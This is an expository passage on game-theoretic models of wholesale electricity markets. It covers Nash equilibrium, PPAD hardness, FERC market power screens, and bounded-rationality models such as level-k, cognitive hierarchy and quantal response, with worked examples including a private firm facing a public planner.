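No firm can gain by deviating from a Nash equilibrium on its own, but several might gain by deviating together. Firms that meet every day can also sustain outcomes that would not be equilibria if they met for only one hour. Kim and Knittel point to the folk theorem, which implies that a range of conduct can be an equilibrium in a repeated game. If firms care enough about future profits, that range can include charging the monopoly price, sustained by the threat of a price war. A regulator who computes the equilibrium of one isolated hour may therefore underestimate how high prices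 can go under the market's rules.

Although no firm has a reason to leave a Nash equilibrium, a firm that is slightly off it may have little reason to move to it. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm that missed its best output by a tenth lost only 1 percent of its profit.

### What firms know about one another

Some analysts argue that if Nash equilibrium works anywhere, it should work in electricity. Hieronymus and colleagues describe an unusual amount of public data, which dates from when utilities were regulated monopolies and had no need for secrecy. The data cover the size and running costs of power plants, hourly consumption in each area, and the limits of the transmission network. Kim and Knittel add that engineers know how efficiently each plant burns its fuel and that fuel prices are public, so anyone can estimate a rival's marginal cost. The firms also play the same game every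 day, and the stakes are high. From May 2000, Californian wholesale prices rose from a typical $20 to $50 per MWh to an average of $100 to $300. At $200, a firm that sells 1,000 MWh an hour takes in $4.8 million a day, enough to pay for skilled traders.

Each of these points needs qualification. Kim and Knittel expected cost data to become scarce, because new independent producers did not face the same reporting rules and existing firms were lobbying to keep their costs private. Engineering costs also differ somewhat from the costs firms act on. In 45 percent of the hours Kim and Knittel studied, the Californian price was below the estimated marginal cost, probably because owners kept plants running at a loss for a few hours rather than pay to shut them down and restart them. And a rival's costs do not reveal its contract position. In the two-firm example, a firm that has secretly sold 6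 GW forward wants to produce 3 GW more than its rival would calculate from costs alone.

Bidding every day gives firms practice, but it also gives them the chance to collude, and not every firm has much at stake. A small firm that trades only a small share of its output in a balancing auction may reasonably decide that hiring a strategist would cost more than it would earn. Whether real bids are best responses has to be tested with data, and the smaller Texas firms give reason to doubt that they always are.

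Even if every firm knew every cost, equilibrium would follow from reasoning alone only in some games. It does in the two-firm market, where each firm's best response is 15 GW minus half its rival's output. Suppose both firms know this and know that both are rational, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Neither firm then produces more than 15 GW, the best response to a rival that produces nothing. So neither produces less than 7.5 GW, the best response to 15 GW. But then neither produces more than 11.25 GW, the best response to 7.5 GW. Repeating this reasoning narrows the range until only the equilibrium of 10 GW is left.

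With a third identical firm, the argument gets no further than its first step. Each firm's best response is 15 GW minus half the combined output of its two rivals. If it expects them to produce 15 GW each, it should produce nothing, and if it expects them to produce nothing, it should produce 15 GW. Every output between zero and 15 GW is a best response to some belief that a rational firm could hold, and further reasoning rules none of them out. The equilibrium is 7.5 GW each, but the firms cannot deduce it from knowing the costs and one another's rationality.

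Knowledge of expectations is missing, so Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions cover what players know about one another's conjectures, as well as about payoffs and rationality. The stricter conditions for three or more players ensure that firms A and B expect the same thing of firm C. Otherwise there would be no single forecast of C's behaviour to form part of an equilibrium.

The failure in the four-firm auction was of this kind. A, B and C each left it to another firm to raise the price. They knew one another's costs but not one another's expectations. Firms can't learn those expectations from a public database of plant costs. They might learn them from long experience, from an industry convention, or perhaps from a consultant who sells them all the same model.

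### Acting as if they optimised

Firms may reach an equilibrium without reasoning their way to it. Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that businesses act as if they maximised profit, much as an expert billiards player makes shots as if he had calculated the angles. On this view, firms that don't act this way lose money and eventually disappear, so an analyst can ignore how the survivors make decisions.

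The two mechanisms are learning and exit, and learning has some support in theory. In Vasin and Vasina's auction model, every price between the competitive and Cournot levels is an equilibrium, but under general conditions only the Cournot outcome is stable when producers keep adapting to one another. Yi and Wei note that other learning models converge in some games but not in others. Whether real generating firms learn is an empirical question.

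The threat of exit puts limited pressure on firms to bid well, because it depends on total profit, much of which comes from owning cheap plants. In the four-firm auction, B earned $6,000 when it naively offered at cost and could have earned $10,000. A firm can make a mistake of that size for a long time and stay in business. Some generators are also publicly owned and may not be trying to maximise profit.

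Worse, exit can remove the wrong firm. Suppose that in the two-firm market, firm 1 produces its equilibrium output of 10 GW and firm 2 mistakenly produces 12 GW. The price falls from $60 to $56. Firm 2 earns $192,000 an hour, $8,000 less than it would have at 10 GW, but firm 1 earns only $160,000. If the less profitable firm exits, the market loses the firm that chose its output correctly. Borenstein and colleagues similarly note that when one firm withholds output to raise the price, its rivals may gain proportionally more than it does. Whenever the price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more than an otherwise identical rival. Selection by relative profit therefore pushes the market towards the competitive price, not the Cournot price.

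### Predicting mergers and rules not yet tried

A regulator has to decide on a merger before it happens. Past prices are of limited help because firms set them under the old ownership and rules and will behave differently under the new ones. An equilibrium model recalculates what each firm would do after the change. Borenstein, Bushnell and Knittel used such simulations to find the demand levels at which market power was likely to become a problem in California, and to estimate the effect of selling the utilities' power plants. Hieronymus and colleagues think simulations have some advantages over measures of market structure, although simulations are complex and expensive.

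The simplest Cournot models also tend to make mergers look unprofitable, as in the example that Hobbs reports. With three identical firms in the earlier market, the price is $55 and each firm earns $112,500 an hour. If two of them merge, the price rises to $60, but the merged firm earns $200,000 an hour, less than the $225,000 that the two earned separately. In this model, the merger harms consumers, but rational firms would not propose it. Real firms may expect a merger to reduce their costs, or their rivals may lack the capacity to take over the sales they give up, and an analyst can add either of these to the model. Without one of them, the analyst is assuming that firms that maximize profit when they bid would agree to an unprofitable merger.

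Any complete description of how firms choose their offers allows predictions of this kind, not only Nash equilibrium. Hortaçsu and colleagues, for example, simulated the Texas mergers with firms of unequal skill. But they first had to estimate each firm's skill from its past bids and then decide how skilled a merged firm would be. Analysts who assume equilibrium can skip both steps, because they take every firm to be as skilled as possible before and after the merger. When a market has not opened yet, there are no past bids to learn from, so assuming equilibrium makes a prediction possible, though not necessarily accurate.

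### How far tractability goes

Yi and Wei say Cournot models are popular because they are tractable and capture the fact that large firms know their output affects the price. Puiu and Hauser trace the tractability to the assumption that each firm directly chooses how much it will sell, which often lets analysts use a shortcut like Hashimoto's and solve a single optimization problem. Real firms cannot choose their sales, because the operator decides how much of each offer to accept. When a model's firms anticipate the operator's decision, the conditions become nonlinear and the shortcut no longer works. Puiu and Hauser find that applications of such models to real markets are scarce or heavily simplified.

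Nash equilibrium is tractable in simple Cournot games, but not in general. Supply function models also have multiple equilibria. When demand is certain, the market uses only one point on each firm's supply schedule, so a firm loses nothing by changing the rest of it. But that unused part determines how much the firm's rivals would sell if they changed their prices, so different shapes support different equilibria.

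Uncertain demand removes many of these equilibria, but usually not all. *Equilibrium Predictions in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Genc, 2010) reviews further ways to narrow the range. One is to discard unstable equilibria. Another uses pivotal suppliers, which are firms whose capacity the market needs to meet demand. A pivotal firm can always abandon a low-priced equilibrium, withhold output and raise the price to the regulator's cap, which rules out the most competitive equilibria. This argument rules out more equilibria when the industry has less spare capacity.

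When several equilibria remain, an analyst must choose one, and the choice can determine the result. In an early study of the British market, Green and Newbery assumed that the two large generators would settle on the symmetric equilibrium that gave them the highest profit. Genc suggests this assumption is one reason their predicted prices were too high. Perfectly rational generators could equally well have played another equilibrium.

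A congested network may have no equilibrium. Hu and Ralph, in *Using EPECs to model bilevel games in restructured electricity markets*, give an example with two generators and one consumer at the corners of a triangle. Generator 0 has higher costs than generator 1. Each submits a bid, and the operator then finds the cheapest dispatch. If the lines have unlimited capacity, there is an equilibrium in which generator 0 bids about 2.23, generator 1 bids about 1.48, and the line between them carries 0.94 units. When Hu and Ralph limit that line to 0.9 units, 4 percent less, there is no longer an equilibrium.

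Their best-response formulas lead to a cycle instead. When generator 1 bids low, at around 1.58, generator 0 does best to bid high, at 3.28, and let the line fill up, because a full line stops its cheaper rival from replacing its output. Generator 1 then raises its bid to 2.56, the point at which the line is only just full. Now generator 0 does better to cut its bid to 2.30 and win back sales. Generator 1 then cuts its bid to 1.58 and the cycle starts again, so no pair of definite bids is a best response on both sides.

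In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each player chooses a definite action. Hu and Ralph's game still has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each generator picks its bid at random with particular probabilities. This gives a regulator a probability distribution over prices instead of a single forecast. To rely on it, the regulator must believe that generators randomise with exactly those probabilities, or at least that each generator's rivals expect its bids with those probabilities.

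Congestion can also produce too many equilibria. In another of Hu and Ralph's examples, one generator sells to one consumer who also bids strategically. The game has one equilibrium if the line's capacity is unlimited. If the line can carry only one unit, the game has a continuous range of equilibria, and that unit may trade at any price between 5 and 6.

For difficult cases, Hu and Ralph propose looking for a local Nash equilibrium, in which no firm can gain by a small change to its bid, though it might gain by a large one. Although they began by assuming full rationality, they defend this approach partly on the grounds that real firms have limited rationality and knowledge, and may adjust their bids only a little at a time.

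### PPAD: why equilibria can be hard to find

In 1950, John Nash proved that every finite game (one with finitely many players and actions) has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. His proof doesn't provide a fast method for finding an equilibrium, and researchers looked for one for half a century. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) then proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, which is strong evidence that no fast method exists.

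PPAD is a family of search problems in which a solution is certain to exist but may be very hard to find. An analogy is a huge building in which every room has at most one door leading in and one door leading out. A visitor starts in a room with a way out but no way in. Since paths never merge, the visitor can't return to an earlier room, and since the building is finite, the path must eventually reach a room with no way out, which is the solution. The visitor can quickly check the doors of any room but has no map. If the building has 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, a computer that checks a billion rooms a second would need about 40 trillion years to visit them all, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in every building.

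A problem belongs to PPAD if one can quickly translate it into a search of this kind. It is PPAD-complete if one can also quickly translate any such search into the problem, so that a fast method for solving it would find the end of the path in every such building. To prove that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, Daskalakis and colleagues turned an arbitrary building into a game that performs arithmetic. Each player chooses "stop" or "go", and the payoffs ensure that, in equilibrium, one player's probability of going equals, for example, the product of two other players' probabilities. Enough of these players together form a computer circuit that describes the building. Daskalakis and colleagues then compressed the construction into a game with three players, and within months Chen and Deng had done it with two.

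*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) concedes that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence that a problem is hard than the better-known NP-completeness. Researchers have identified thousands of NP-complete problems but only a handful of PPAD-complete ones, and PPAD problems could turn out to be easy even if NP-complete problems are hard. Finding a Nash equilibrium is very unlikely to be NP-complete, because proofs of NP-completeness rely on the possibility that a problem has no solution, and a Nash equilibrium always exists. However, the problem does become NP-complete if an analyst wants a particular equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff.

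Cryptographers have since strengthened the case that PPAD problems are hard. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several such results, including one by Bitansky and colleagues from 2022 that links the difficulty of PPAD to mathematical problems that underlie encryption.

Finding an approximate equilibrium is easier, but the general guarantees are loose. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites an October 2026 algorithm for two-player games that gets below what researchers called the 1/3 barrier, meaning that neither player could gain as much as a third of the range of possible payoffs by changing strategy. A third of that range would be a great deal of money for a power company.

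A simple Cournot model is still easy to solve. PPAD-completeness concerns the worst case among all finite games, and the worst cases are artificial games whose payoffs encode a computer circuit. In a Cournot game with a straight-line demand curve and constant marginal costs, a firm's best response depends only on its rivals' total output and changes smoothly with it. The game reduces to one optimization problem with a single peak, which a computer can find easily. Many other special classes of games are easy too. Linear programming solves two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and Daskalakis and colleagues mention a fast approximation method for games in which only the number of players choosing each action matters, not who they are.

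Yi and Wei cite the PPAD-completeness of computing a Nash equilibrium as a reason to doubt that market participants play one. This objection doesn't apply to their own model, a linear Cournot game between two producers, whose equilibrium can be worked out by hand. It is more relevant to the games power companies play, where plants are either on or off and offers have dozens of steps. Ten plants give 1,024 on/off combinations for a single hour. The result means that analysts can't assume a fast method exists for all such games, though it doesn't show that any particular electricity market is hard to solve. If analysts with large computers can't find an equilibrium, it is hard to see how the firms would.

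### How regulators screen for market power

FERC must approve many mergers and decides which companies may sell wholesale power at market prices instead of regulated ones. Its routine tests use no equilibrium model. To sell at market prices, a company must show that it lacks market power or that adequate safeguards are in place. FERC's *Horizontal Market Power* describes two initial screens. The market share screen, which has a 20 percent threshold, compares the seller's uncommitted capacity, roughly what it has not promised to customers, with that of the whole market in each season. Under the pivotal supplier screen, a seller fails if the market could not meet annual peak demand without that seller.

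Each screen is a check on the other. The firm that had 4 percent of a region's capacity but was indispensable on a hot afternoon would pass the first screen and fail the second. The table below applies both screens to the four-firm auction, assuming that its demand of 1,200 MWh is the annual peak and that none of the capacity is committed. The last column starts from the case in which every firm offers at cost.

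| Firm | Share of capacity | Market share screen | Pivotal supplier screen | Could it gain by raising the price alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| B | 29% | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| C | 14% | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| D | 38% | Fail | Pass | No |

A and C pass both screens, although either could raise the price from $20 to nearly $30. D fails one screen even though its plants are too expensive to run.

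A seller that fails a screen can try to clear itself with a more detailed analysis, the Delivered Price Test. The test counts only plants that could deliver power at a cost no more than 5 percent above the market price, and repeats the count for ten combinations of season and demand. In the example, with a market price of $20, the test excludes D. The other three firms then each have between 23 and 46 percent of the capacity, all three are pivotal, and the HHI is about 3,600, above FERC's threshold of 2,500. So an analyst can find the market power here by counting the right plants, without modelling anyone's behaviour. But A and C passed the screens, so they would not have to take the test.

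The law firm Troutman (2019) reported that FERC no longer required even the screens from sellers in regions where the grid operator runs energy, ancillary services and capacity markets under approved monitoring and mitigation. These regions, which cover much of the country, rely instead on watching suppliers' offers. Genc explains that some American operators check whether a supplier, or a group of suppliers, is pivotal, and if so replace its offers with a reference level based on its marginal cost. The operator needs to know what the plants cost to run, but it doesn't have to predict how anyone will bid. FERC's enforcement office also reviews conduct after the fact (Chatterjee 2024).

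For mergers, FERC relies mainly on the HHI, calculated with the same Delivered Price Test. In 1998 it invited comments on using computer models to assess mergers, but by 2002 it had not required such models. Hieronymus and colleagues, who have all carried out market power studies for companies with cases before FERC, see the lack of an agreed threshold for simulated price increases as a practical obstacle. Regulators have published thresholds for concentration, so a company can tell in advance whether its merger is likely to pass. The Department of Justice has been more willing to use simulations and had begun using them for some mergers by 2002.

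FERC can still consider equilibrium models in its decisions. Its staff have built some, including the Cournot model of the Eastern Interconnection, and FERC (2012) allows parties that intervene in a merger case to submit alternative analyses with supporting data.

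## What models of limited reasoning predict

An analyst who gives up Nash equilibrium needs another rule for predicting what firms will do, because "not fully rational" is compatible with almost any behaviour. Three common rules are level-k reasoning, the cognitive hierarchy and quantal response equilibrium. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, explain which part of full rationality each one relaxes. In level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy, players choose exact best responses to their beliefs about one another, but those beliefs may be wrong. In a quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about how often others will choose each action, but make mistakes when they respond.

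### Level-k reasoning

A level-0 player does not think about its rivals at all. The analyst has to assume what it does, and usually assumes that it picks at random. A level-1 player best responds to the belief that its rivals are level 0, a level-2 player to the belief that they are level 1, and so on. With two firms, let Bᵢ(q) be firm i's best response when its rival j produces q. Then firm i's output at level k is

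qᵢ(k) = Bᵢ(qⱼ(k − 1)) for k ≥ 1.

Every firm above level 0 optimises perfectly given its beliefs. Its only error is assuming that its rival reasons exactly one step less than it does, which cannot be true of both firms.

In the earlier two-firm market, each firm's best response is 15 GW minus half its rival's output. Suppose a level-0 firm is equally likely to produce anything from zero to 30 GW, the output at which it alone would drive the price down to cost. Its average output is 15 GW, and because the demand curve is a straight line, a rival needs only that average to choose its best response. A level-1 firm therefore produces 7.5 GW, a level-2 firm 11.25 GW and a level-3 firm 9.375 GW. These numbers appeared earlier as steps in a computer's search for the equilibrium, but here each is a firm's final decision.

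If both firms are level 0, the price averages $40. If both are level 1, it is $70, at level 2 it is $55, and at level 3 it is $62.50. The formula for level k is 60 − 20(−½)ᵏ, so the gap from the Nash price of $60 halves and changes sign with each level. Runco (2015), in *Bounded Rationality in a Cournot Duopoly Game*, finds that output, profit and welfare also alternate around their Nash values between odd and even levels when two profit-seeking firms face linear demand. An analyst who knows that firms reason imperfectly, but not how far they reason, can't tell whether the Nash forecast is too high or too low.

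The $70 price is also what a cartel would charge. Two level-1 firms produce 15 GW between them, the total that maximises their joint profit, and each earns $225,000 an hour instead of the $200,000 it would earn at the Nash equilibrium. The firms did not collude; each limited its output because it expected the other to oversupply the market. A regulator who assumed full rationality and saw that price would probably open an investigation.

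When the firms' levels differ, a firm earns the most by reasoning exactly one level above its rival. Against a level-1 rival, a level-2 firm earns about $253,000 an hour because its belief about the rival is correct, while a level-3 firm earns about $246,000 because it overestimates the rival's level.

Level-k reasoning may also explain the misjudged auction described earlier, in which A, B and C each left it to another firm to raise the price. Suppose level-0 firms offer power at cost. A level-1 firm earns the most by offering just under $30. A level-2 firm expects its rivals to do this, so it can offer at cost and still sell everything at the high price, though other low offers would earn just as much. The firms would get nearly $30 per MWh if all three were level-1, but might get only $20 if all three were level-2.

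### The cognitive hierarchy

Camerer and colleagues change the beliefs and leave the rest alone. In their model, a player who takes k steps of thinking believes that the others are spread over all the lower steps. If f(h) is the true share of players who take h steps, the k-step player believes it to be

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)] for h < k,

and zero for h ≥ k. Each player knows how common the less thoughtful players are relative to one another, but overlooks everyone who thinks as hard as it does or harder.

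Camerer and colleagues model the true share of players who take k steps of reasoning with a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ)τᵏ/k!, with a single parameter τ, the average number of steps. They reason that each further step strains working memory more, so fewer and fewer players go on to the next. They suggest an average of 1.5 steps, based on laboratory games. At that average, 22 percent of players don't think strategically at all, 33 percent take one step, 25 percent take two, and about 19 percent take three or more.

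In the two-firm market, a two-step firm then believes there is a 40 percent chance that its rival picks its output at random, averaging 15 GW, and a 60 percent chance that its rival produces 7.5 GW. It expects the rival to produce 10.5 GW on average, so it produces 9.75 GW. The table compares the two models when both firms take the same number of steps.

| Steps | Level-k output (GW) | Level-k price | Cognitive hierarchy output (GW) | Cognitive hierarchy price |
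|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | $40.00 | 15 | $40.00 |
| 1 | 7.5 | $70.00 | 7.5 | $70.00 |
| 2 | 11.25 | $55.00 | 9.75 | $61.00 |
| 3 | 9.375 | $62.50 | 9.87 | $60.53 |

The wide swings largely disappear after the first step. Runco reports the same comparison in general terms and finds that the models agree at steps 0 and 1, but the two-step firm produces less in the cognitive hierarchy, and the three-step firm may produce more or less, depending on a parameter.

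The average price across random pairs of firms from this population would be $59.23, or $57.89 for level-k firms with the same mix of levels. Both are close to the Nash price because firms that produce too much offset firms that produce too little. But a real market with two large firms has only one pair, and if both were one-step firms, the price would still be $70.

Camerer and colleagues prefer their version partly because players who take more steps of reasoning have more accurate beliefs, and those who take many steps have a nearly correct picture of the whole population. In the older level-k model, a level-8 player believes that everyone else is level 7. They also point out that level-k reasoning makes implausible predictions in some games, such as a market-entry game where players at odd levels do the opposite of players at even levels. However, even the players who take the most steps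 in the cognitive hierarchy do not converge on Nash behaviour. In the example, they settle at about 9.90 GW instead of 10 because they allow for rivals who choose at random.

### Quantal response equilibrium and prospect theory

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept correct beliefs and dropped exact best responses. Players in their model choose better actions more often than worse ones, and assume that other players do so too. In the usual logit form, firm i chooses output q with probability

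Pᵢ(q) = exp[λπ̄ᵢ(q)] / Σ exp[λπ̄ᵢ(q′)],

where the sum runs over all the outputs q′ open to it, and π̄ᵢ(q) is its expected profit from q, given how often its rivals choose each of their own outputs. The rivals' probabilities come from the same formula, so an equilibrium is a set of probabilities that reproduces itself. The parameter λ measures precision. At λ = 0, firms choose at random, and as λ grows, mistakes die out and the outcome approaches a Nash equilibrium.

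In the two-firm market, a firm's expected profit falls by $2,000 an hour if its output is 1 GW away from the best choice, by $8,000 at 2 GW and by $32,000 at 4 GW. If profit is measured in thousands of dollars and λ is 1/16, the firm chooses an output 1 GW away 88 percent as often as the best one, 2 GW away 61 percent as often, and 4 GW away 14 percent as often. Its outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 GW, centred on the best response to its rival's average output. Both firms' curves are centred on 10 GW, so the average price is the Nash price of $60.

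Society is still worse off on average, because welfare falls with the square of the distance between total output and the competitive 30 GW. Falling short of the Nash output therefore lowers welfare by more than exceeding it by the same amount raises it. In the example, the average welfare loss rises from $100,000 to $108,000 an hour. Runco also finds that choices spread around the Nash level and that welfare is lower than at the Nash equilibrium. The result also holds in his version of noisy introspection, a related model in which each further step of reasoning about a rival is less reliable.

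The errors cancel only because firms can err equally in both directions. If neither firm can generate more than 12 GW, the Nash equilibrium stays at 10 GW each, but firms can no longer make the largest overproduction mistakes. As a result, average output falls to about 9.6 GW and the average price rises to nearly $62. A Nash forecast is therefore most likely to be wrong in this way when plants are close to full capacity, which is also when market power matters most.

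A more basic objection is that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in any such game if the analyst may choose the errors freely, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok showed in 2008. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey reply in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018) that this freedom disappears under the standard assumption that errors are independent and come from the same distribution for every action. The model then rules out, for example, a player choosing the worse of two actions more than half the time.

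That reply is a better defense of the theory than of its application to power markets. Goeree and colleagues note that the noise can represent either bounded rationality or factors the analyst does not observe. A generator that offers less than its calculated best response may have made a mistake, or it may have a boiler fault that is not recorded in the analyst's data. Such faults are not independent from hour to hour and tend to reduce output.

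Models of limited reasoning often make a single prediction where Nash equilibrium allows several, and this advantage does not depend on measuring mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey show that, as the noise in the logit model shrinks to zero, the model selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game. In *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013) make a related argument about level-k and similar models, that even if players eventually learn to play an equilibrium, their first choices can determine which one. Analysts of supply functions must choose among a range of equilibria, so help with that choice could be more useful to them than a correction to the price.

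Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, instead concerns how people value risky outcomes. In this theory, people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain and give too much weight to small probabilities. *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria* (2025) applies it to consumers who buy electricity through an aggregator, a company that purchases power for a community. Early in the day, each consumer can buy a quantity at a fixed price. Those who later need more pay a charge that varies at random, for instance because wind and solar output fluctuate. The paper compares the equilibrium among rational consumers with the one among consumers who behave as prospect theory predicts. Because the model covers buyers, it does not directly show whether generators play Cournot. If generators had similar preferences, they might sell more power forward to avoid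 losses, which would lower the spot price through an effect that a standard Nash-Cournot model omits.

### A private firm and a public planner

Yi and Wei apply level-k reasoning to a market with one private generator and one public one. This is a mixed duopoly, meaning that only one of the two sellers seeks profit. They posted the paper in 2024 and presented it that year as *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Electricity Markets*. The revised version of November 2026 has "Mixed Duopoly Markets" in its title instead and treats electricity as an example of a more general problem.

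The price is b − aQ, where Q is total output, a is the slope of the demand curve, and b is the price at which consumers would buy nothing (in the earlier formulas, b was the slope). Both sellers can generate at the same constant cost c. Firm S maximises its profit, while planner B maximises social welfare, which is the value of the power to consumers minus the cost of generating it. The planner can deliver at most f because either its plant or the line from the plant has limited capacity.

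The formulas are simpler with one abbreviation. Let M = (b − c)/a, the total output at which the price equals marginal cost and welfare is highest. Capacity f is no larger than M. The best responses are then

B_S(q_B) = (M − q_B)/2,

B_B(q_S) = min{M − q_S, f}.

The planner fills as much of the gap between the firm's output and M as its capacity allows. The firm fills only half of the gap between the planner's output and M, because producing more would lower the price too much. In the Nash equilibrium, the planner produces its full capacity, f, and the firm produces (M − f)/2.

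Yi and Wei set a = b = 1 and c = 0.25 in their numerical examples, so M is 0.75. Multiplying every quantity by 40 gives M = 30 GW and turns the model into the earlier two-firm market, with a planner in place of firm 2. Welfare ratios stay the same. Planner capacities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 become 12, 20 and 28 GW.

At level 0, each seller produces the average of its feasible range, which is M/2 for the firm and f/2 for the planner. The level-1 firm responds to f/2 by producing M/2 − f/4. To find its output at higher levels, take two steps at a time. A level-k firm expects a level-(k − 1) planner, and that planner expects a level-(k − 2) firm. If the planner has enough capacity, it leaves a gap exactly as large as the output it expects from the firm, and the level-k firm fills half of that gap. The firm's output therefore halves every two levels, until the planner it expects is running at full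 capacity. From then on, the firm produces its Nash output. In symbols,

q_S(k) = max{M/2^(k/2 + 1), (M − f)/2} for even k,

q_S(k) = max{(M − f/2)/2^((k + 1)/2), (M − f)/2} for odd k.

The planner's output follows directly, since a level-k planner fills the gap that a level-(k − 1) firm would leave:

q_B(k) = min{M − q_S(k − 1), f} for k ≥ 1.

With a planner capacity of 28 GW, the outputs are as follows.

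| Level | Firm's output (GW) | Planner's output (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 22 |
| 3 | 4 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 26 |
| 5 | 2 | 26.25 |
| 6 | 1.875 | 28 |
| 7 | 1 | 28 |

The firm needs seven levels to reach its Nash output of 1 GW. If the planner's capacity were 12 GW, the firm would need only two.

As the level of reasoning rises, the firm's output only falls and the planner's only rises, whereas the outputs of two profit-seeking firms swing above and below the equilibrium. In Runco's kind of market, the swings occur because both level-0 firms produce more than the Nash output, so both level-1 firms cut back too much, and then both level-2 firms produce too much again. Here the firm starts above its Nash output and the planner starts below. A planner that expects too much from the firm produces too little, and a firm that expects too little from the planner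 produces too much, so the firm stays above its Nash output and the planner stays below.

### Why the planner should think exactly one step ahead

Yi and Wei prove that, for a firm at any level k, welfare is highest when the planner is at level k + 1. This is almost true by definition. A level-(k + 1) planner correctly believes that the firm is at level k and chooses the output that maximises welfare given that belief, so no other output can do better, although another may do as well.

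A level-1 firm produces 8 GW. If the planner has 28 GW of capacity and reasons at level 2, it adds 22 GW, which brings total output to the ideal 30 GW with no welfare loss. A level-1 planner produces only 15 GW because it expects 15 GW from the firm, and the loss is $49,000 an hour. A planner at level 6 or above expects 2 GW or less from the firm, so it runs at full capacity. Total output rises to 36 GW, the price falls to $28, below the $40 cost of generating, and the loss is $36,000 an hour. A planner that used the Nash equilibrium to predict the firm's output would make the same mistake.

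The planner's depth of reasoning hardly matters when its capacity is small. A planner limited to 12 GW produces at full capacity at every level above 0. A naive private firm then raises welfare because it produces more. Yi and Wei show this by dividing seven levels of reasoning between the two sellers. When the planner's capacity is 12 or 20 GW, welfare is higher with a level-1 firm and a level-6 planner than with a level-3 firm and a level-4 planner, even though only the level-4 planner predicts its rival correctly.

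A real planner would not know the firm's level. Yi and Wei therefore ask which planner output gives the best worst-case result if the firm could be at any level. The answer is the planner's level-2 output. Over all levels, the firm's output lies between (M − f)/2 and M/2. Welfare depends only on how far total output is from M, so the planner limits its worst loss by preparing for the middle of that range, M/2 − f/4. A level-1 firm produces exactly this amount because it responds to f/2, the middle of the planner's range, and its straight-line best response maps the middle of one range to the middle of the other. Preparing for the midpoint is therefore the same as expecting a level-1 firm, which is what a level-2 planner does.

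If the planner has 28 GW of capacity, the firm might produce anything from 1 to 15 GW. The planner prepares for 8 GW by producing 22 GW, which limits its loss to $49,000 an hour. If it produced its Nash output of 28 GW instead, it could lose as much as $169,000 an hour.

Knowing how common each level of reasoning is would raise welfare only slightly in the example. When Yi and Wei assume a Poisson distribution with an average level of 1.5, the planner's best output falls from 22 to about 21.4 GW, and average welfare improves by about $400 an hour. The gain could be larger with other distributions.

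### The price of rationality

Yi and Wei define the price of rationality as social welfare at Nash equilibrium divided by social welfare when the sellers follow level-k reasoning. This ratio measures how far a Nash analysis overstates welfare (if above 1) or understates it (if below 1).

When both sellers are at level 1 and f is 0.3, the firm and the planner each produce 0.3. Total output is 0.6, compared with 0.525 at the Nash equilibrium. Welfare, (a/2)[M² − (M − Q)²], is 0.270 at level 1 and 0.256 at the Nash equilibrium, so the price of rationality is about 0.95. The table shows results for this capacity and two larger ones, with prices in the dollars of the two-firm market.

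| Planner's capacity f | Nash price | Price, both at level 1 | Price of rationality, level 1 | Price, both at level 2 | Price of rationality, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (12 GW) | $58 | $52 | 0.95 | $58 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (20 GW) | $50 | $50 | 1.00 | $45 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 (28 GW) | $42 | $54 | 1.06 | $41 | just under 1 |

At level 1, the firm underestimates the planner's output and produces more than its Nash output, which helps consumers, while the planner overestimates the firm's output and may produce less than its Nash output, which hurts them. A small planner runs at full capacity anyway, so only the firm's error affects consumers, and they benefit. A large planner leaves much of its capacity idle, and the harm from its error outweighs the benefit from the firm's.

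At a capacity of 20 GW, the two errors cancel, so the Nash analysis predicts the price and welfare exactly. But the firm produces 10 GW instead of the predicted 5 and earns twice the predicted profit. Accurate price predictions therefore don't prove that firms are playing the equilibrium.

Yi and Wei prove that when the planner reasons less deeply than the firm, the price of rationality is never below 1. When the planner reasons at least as deeply, whether it falls below 1 depends on capacity and on the exact levels of reasoning. With 28 GW of capacity, moving both sellers from level 1 to level 2 changes a 6 percent overstatement of welfare into a tiny understatement.

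The welfare ratio can also understate errors. At 28 GW and level 1, welfare is within 6 percent of the Nash figure, but the price is $12 higher than predicted, an error of more than a quarter. The ratio changes little because most of the value consumers get from electricity comes from units they would buy at either price. A regulator concerned about bills should therefore look at the price as well.

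Yi and Wei also let the planner maximise welfare plus γ times the firm's profit, where γ may be negative. If both sellers have the same level above 0 and the planner chooses γ well, welfare is never below the Nash benchmark. Suppose both are at level 2, the planner has 12 GW, and γ is 0.5. The firm expects the planner to hold output down to 7.5 GW to protect the firm's profit, so it raises its own output from 9 to 11.25 GW. But the planner actually still produces 12 GW. The price falls from $58 to $53.50, and the firm earns about $10,000 an hour less than if the planner had ignored its profit.

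This works only because the firm is wrong about the planner. At a Nash equilibrium, beliefs are correct, so no value of γ improves on zero. A generator that met the same planner every day would presumably notice eventually that the planner never held back.

### What these predictions depend on

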